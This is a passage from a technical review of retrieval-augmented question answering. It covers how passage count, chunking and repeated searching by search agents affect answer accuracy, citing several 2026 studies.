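| 4 | 80.7% | 77.8% | 40.8% | 425 |
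| 5 | 83.4% | 79.6% | 36.7% | 470 |

When the number of passages rose from three to five, retrieval improved by 5.6 points but exact match fell by 11.4. The set-up, rather than distraction from the extra passages, may have caused much of the decline. The system cut off inputs at 512 tokens, and the prompt placed the question after the passages. With five passages, the average input was already close to the limit, so some prompts may have lost part of the question. Testing a reader with a longer input limit would show how much of the decline is due to distraction. FiD gained from extra passages in Song and colleagues' experiments, so adding passages does not always hurt.

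Evidence can also be lost before the search begins, and then no retriever can recover it. Muthyam's system divided each paragraph into pieces and discarded very short ones. Discarding them removed the answer for 23 of the 500 questions when pieces could be up to 80 tokens long, and for three when they could be up to 140.

### Systems that search repeatedly

Many current systems let a language model search several times and write new queries based on what it has found. These systems, often called search agents, could make up for a retriever's mistakes by searching again.

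When the reader can't answer from memory, a correct answer depends almost entirely on finding the evidence. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examines 366 questions for which some agents retrieved the labelled evidence and others did not. On these questions, agents that found the evidence answered 73.8% correctly, and those that missed it answered 2.2% correctly. GPT-4o, by contrast, answered 64.8% of the Re-DocRED questions without any passage.

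Comparing agents on the same questions removes differences in difficulty, but agents that search well may also be better at answering. Agents that succeeded made 14 fewer searches on average than those that failed, so more searching does not indicate recovery. The paper suggests that agents often search for longer because they are failing.

A better retriever also helps when the agent stays the same. In *Agentic-R* (2026), a retriever trained for a search agent raised average exact match across seven datasets by about 2.6 points compared with the general-purpose retriever E5, so repeated searching had not fully made up for E5's weaknesses. Retraining the agent to work with the new retriever added another 1.9 points, but a further round of training for both did not help.

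An agent can recover when its first search misses the document with the answer. *Bridging Static and Agentic RAG for Taiwanese Historical Question Answering* (2026) compared an agent with a system that searches once. For 18 of 120 questions, the agent missed this document in its first search but found it in a later one. Its answers to these questions scored 0.54 points higher on average than those of the single-search system.

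The agent can also abandon good evidence. One question asked for the final amount of a transfer. In its second search, the agent looked for the "total amount allocated" instead, found a later, separate transfer, and scored 2.00, compared with 4.75 for the single search. The agent's successive queries shared fewer words on questions where it outscored the single search than on questions where it scored lower. This may be because a slightly reworded query returns much the same passages, but the two groups may also contain different kinds of questions.

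Better retrieval may not improve answers if the agent doesn't open the documents it finds. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested two agents, based on Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, on 100 questions with a misleading hint. Showing 20 results per search instead of five raised recall of the correct documents by 8.6 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 14.0). But the agents did not open a correct document more often, and accuracy rose by only 0.5 points (interval −5.0 to 6.0). The experiment is too small to rule out a moderate gain in accuracy.

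The agents' accuracy depended more on the hint. A correct hint raised Qwen3.5's accuracy from 29% to 46% and Nemotron's from 13% to 34%. A wrong hint lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy to 26% but raised Nemotron's to 19%, although both agents named the wrong candidate more often.

None of these experiments isolated mistakes caused by surface cues. An agent may recover easily from a mismatch between two forms of a name, because it can try the other form. A preference for short passages may be harder to overcome, since the same passage vectors affect every search. *Rethinking Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) describes a design that could test this. In one version, the agent makes one, two or three searches, receives five passages each time and answers after every search. In another, it decides when to stop, and the score falls by about 5% for each extra search. Researchers could add short distractor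 passages to the collection. When a distractor outranks the evidence in the first search, they could count how often the agent finds the evidence in a later one.
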